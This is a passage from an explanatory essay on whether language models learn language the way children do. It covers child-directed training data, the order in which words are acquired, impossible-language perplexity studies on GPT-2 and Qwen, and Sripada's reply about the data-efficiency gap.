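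Speech to children does not seem to be especially useful for training language models. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites inconsistent benefits for grammar in English, French and German. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and LLMs learn by different computations. But speech to children may help them mainly by holding their attention or directing it to an object. A model that receives only text could not benefit from this, even if it learned the way children do.

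### The order in which skills appear

If models and children learned in the same way, we would expect them to acquire words and grammar in a similar order. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a model during training and testing each one. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, warn that apparent stages of development may only reflect the order of the training text. If developers train a model on children's stories first and contracts last, it will learn "bear" before "plaintiff", as children do, even if it learns in a different way from them.

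In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared when children and language models learn roughly 600 common words. A word's frequency had far more effect on when the models learned it than on when children did. Children usually say "ball" before "of", although "of" is much more common, probably because they can see and throw a ball. The difference in order may therefore come as much from the models' lack of senses as from how they learn.

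Children also hear more complex sentences as they grow older. Several BabyLM teams tried to imitate this by giving their models simple text first, but it didn't consistently help.

There is less evidence about how models learn what words refer to. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) points out that the usual tests of child-scale models leave out the biases that help children learn words, such as mutual exclusivity. If a child sees a cup and an unfamiliar tool and hears the new word "dax", she will usually assume it means the tool. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar bias in transformers, but only after training them on many small artificial languages chosen for the purpose.

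### Impossible languages

The speech a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, yet children who grow up with the same language learn much the same grammar. Noam Chomsky explains this by a universal grammar, a set of inborn limits on the languages a child can learn. These limits would also explain why some conceivable languages don't exist, such as one that puts a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb.

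In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the New York Times that LLMs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, LLMs can't explain why human languages take the forms they do, or how children learn them so quickly. This resembles the objection that a hypothesis flexible enough to fit any data explains little.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission* by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. "She feeds the old grey cat" might become "cat grey old the feeds She", or "She feed the old grey cat s", with the verb ending moved four words later. They trained five models on each language and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The models learned English most efficiently and did worst when the words in each sentence were randomly shuffled.

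In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested larger models on similar languages. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was on these languages than on the matching version of normal English. The two Qwen models have 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Smaller Qwen | Larger Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
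| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| A random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

We can learn little about a model's biases from the last row. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so a random shuffle can add as much as 22 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. A fixed rule such as reversal keeps all the information in the sentence. A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well on the original and reversed sentences, so any gap must come from the learner.

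In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that the fixed shuffle is a separate language for each sentence length, which any learner would find harder. They also say that models learned several of the other altered languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the original study, reply that every altered version was harder for its models to learn, and that a bias doesn't have to be absolute to be informative.

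Both sides are partly right. GPT-2 learned some of these languages more easily than others. But in Jia and colleagues' tests, reversing whole sentences raised its perplexity by only 1.1%. That could hardly explain why nobody speaks that way, unless small differences build up over many generations.

Even these small differences may not hold for other languages. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) compared how well GPT-2 learned nine real languages and versions of them changed in six ways. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. This count ignores the size of each difference, and Ziv and colleagues admit that their training settings could have affected the results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) also found that ease of learning did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones.

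By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's final error was more than twice as high on reversed English as on normal English. However, the comparison used only one trained model per language, so chance may account for some of the gap.

*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment. Richard Lewis, Sripada's collaborator, is one of the researchers. They used artificial languages that resemble several people dictating separate messages, taking turns one word at a time. With three speakers, the last two words don't help predict the next, which depends on words further back. GPT-2 learned languages with up to nine speakers almost perfectly, but took longer as the number grew.

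GPT-2 learns connections between nearby words faster than connections between distant ones, though it can learn both. People probably also favour nearby connections, because their memory fades, but fading memory can't explain this bias in a transformer. A model that learned by filling gaps in text was not slower to learn distant connections, so McInnerney and colleagues suggest that predicting one word at a time may cause the bias. If so, part of the cause may be the same in people, since they also process speech in order.

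The Qwen models already knew English before they saw the altered versions, which made those versions easier to learn, just as knowing English helps people learn Pig Latin quickly. The small gaps for these models therefore don't show that a large model could learn an impossible language from scratch as easily as English.

A network's biases can also change. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a specially structured starting point made a model favour natural language over impossible versions of it. So even if ordinary LLMs lack some of a child's biases, other neural networks may have them.

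We also know less about people than the argument assumes. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Other researchers cite the same study as evidence that the brain processes the two differently. Researchers also can't raise a child on an impossible language to see whether the child learns it.

### Sripada's furniture reply

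Sripada responds to the data gap by borrowing John Locke's question of how the mind comes to be furnished. He says LLMs may acquire their furniture less efficiently than people do but still end up with much the same arrangement. He also thinks a few small design changes might close much of the gap, just as residual connections made very deep networks trainable. He allows that the gap may instead exist because children have rich innate structure.

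The size of the gap is some evidence against a shared strategy, although different histories can lead to the same strategy, as they would if Ben had copied his formula instead of discovering it. Suppose one pupil hears twenty English plurals and works out that you usually add an "s", while another memorises thousands of plurals. Both will say "dogs", but the second won't know the plural of a new word. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a picture of two. Most of the children said "wugs", which they could not have memorised. A learner that needs far more examples is more likely to be like the second pupil, though it may eventually find the rule, as Nanda's transformer did with modular addition.

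A model trained on trillions of words may form questions correctly because it has read thousands of similar ones, so its success on familiar sentences is weak evidence that it uses the rule a child would. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, and results on them give Sripada's reply some support. The LLMs that Loo and colleagues tested learned invented adjectives such as "wudsy" from a few examples, much as people did. But the rules for those adjectives combined ideas such as "blue" and "small", which the models had already learned from vast amounts of text. The experiment didn't test whether they could learn an unfamiliar grammar from as little evidence as a child needs.
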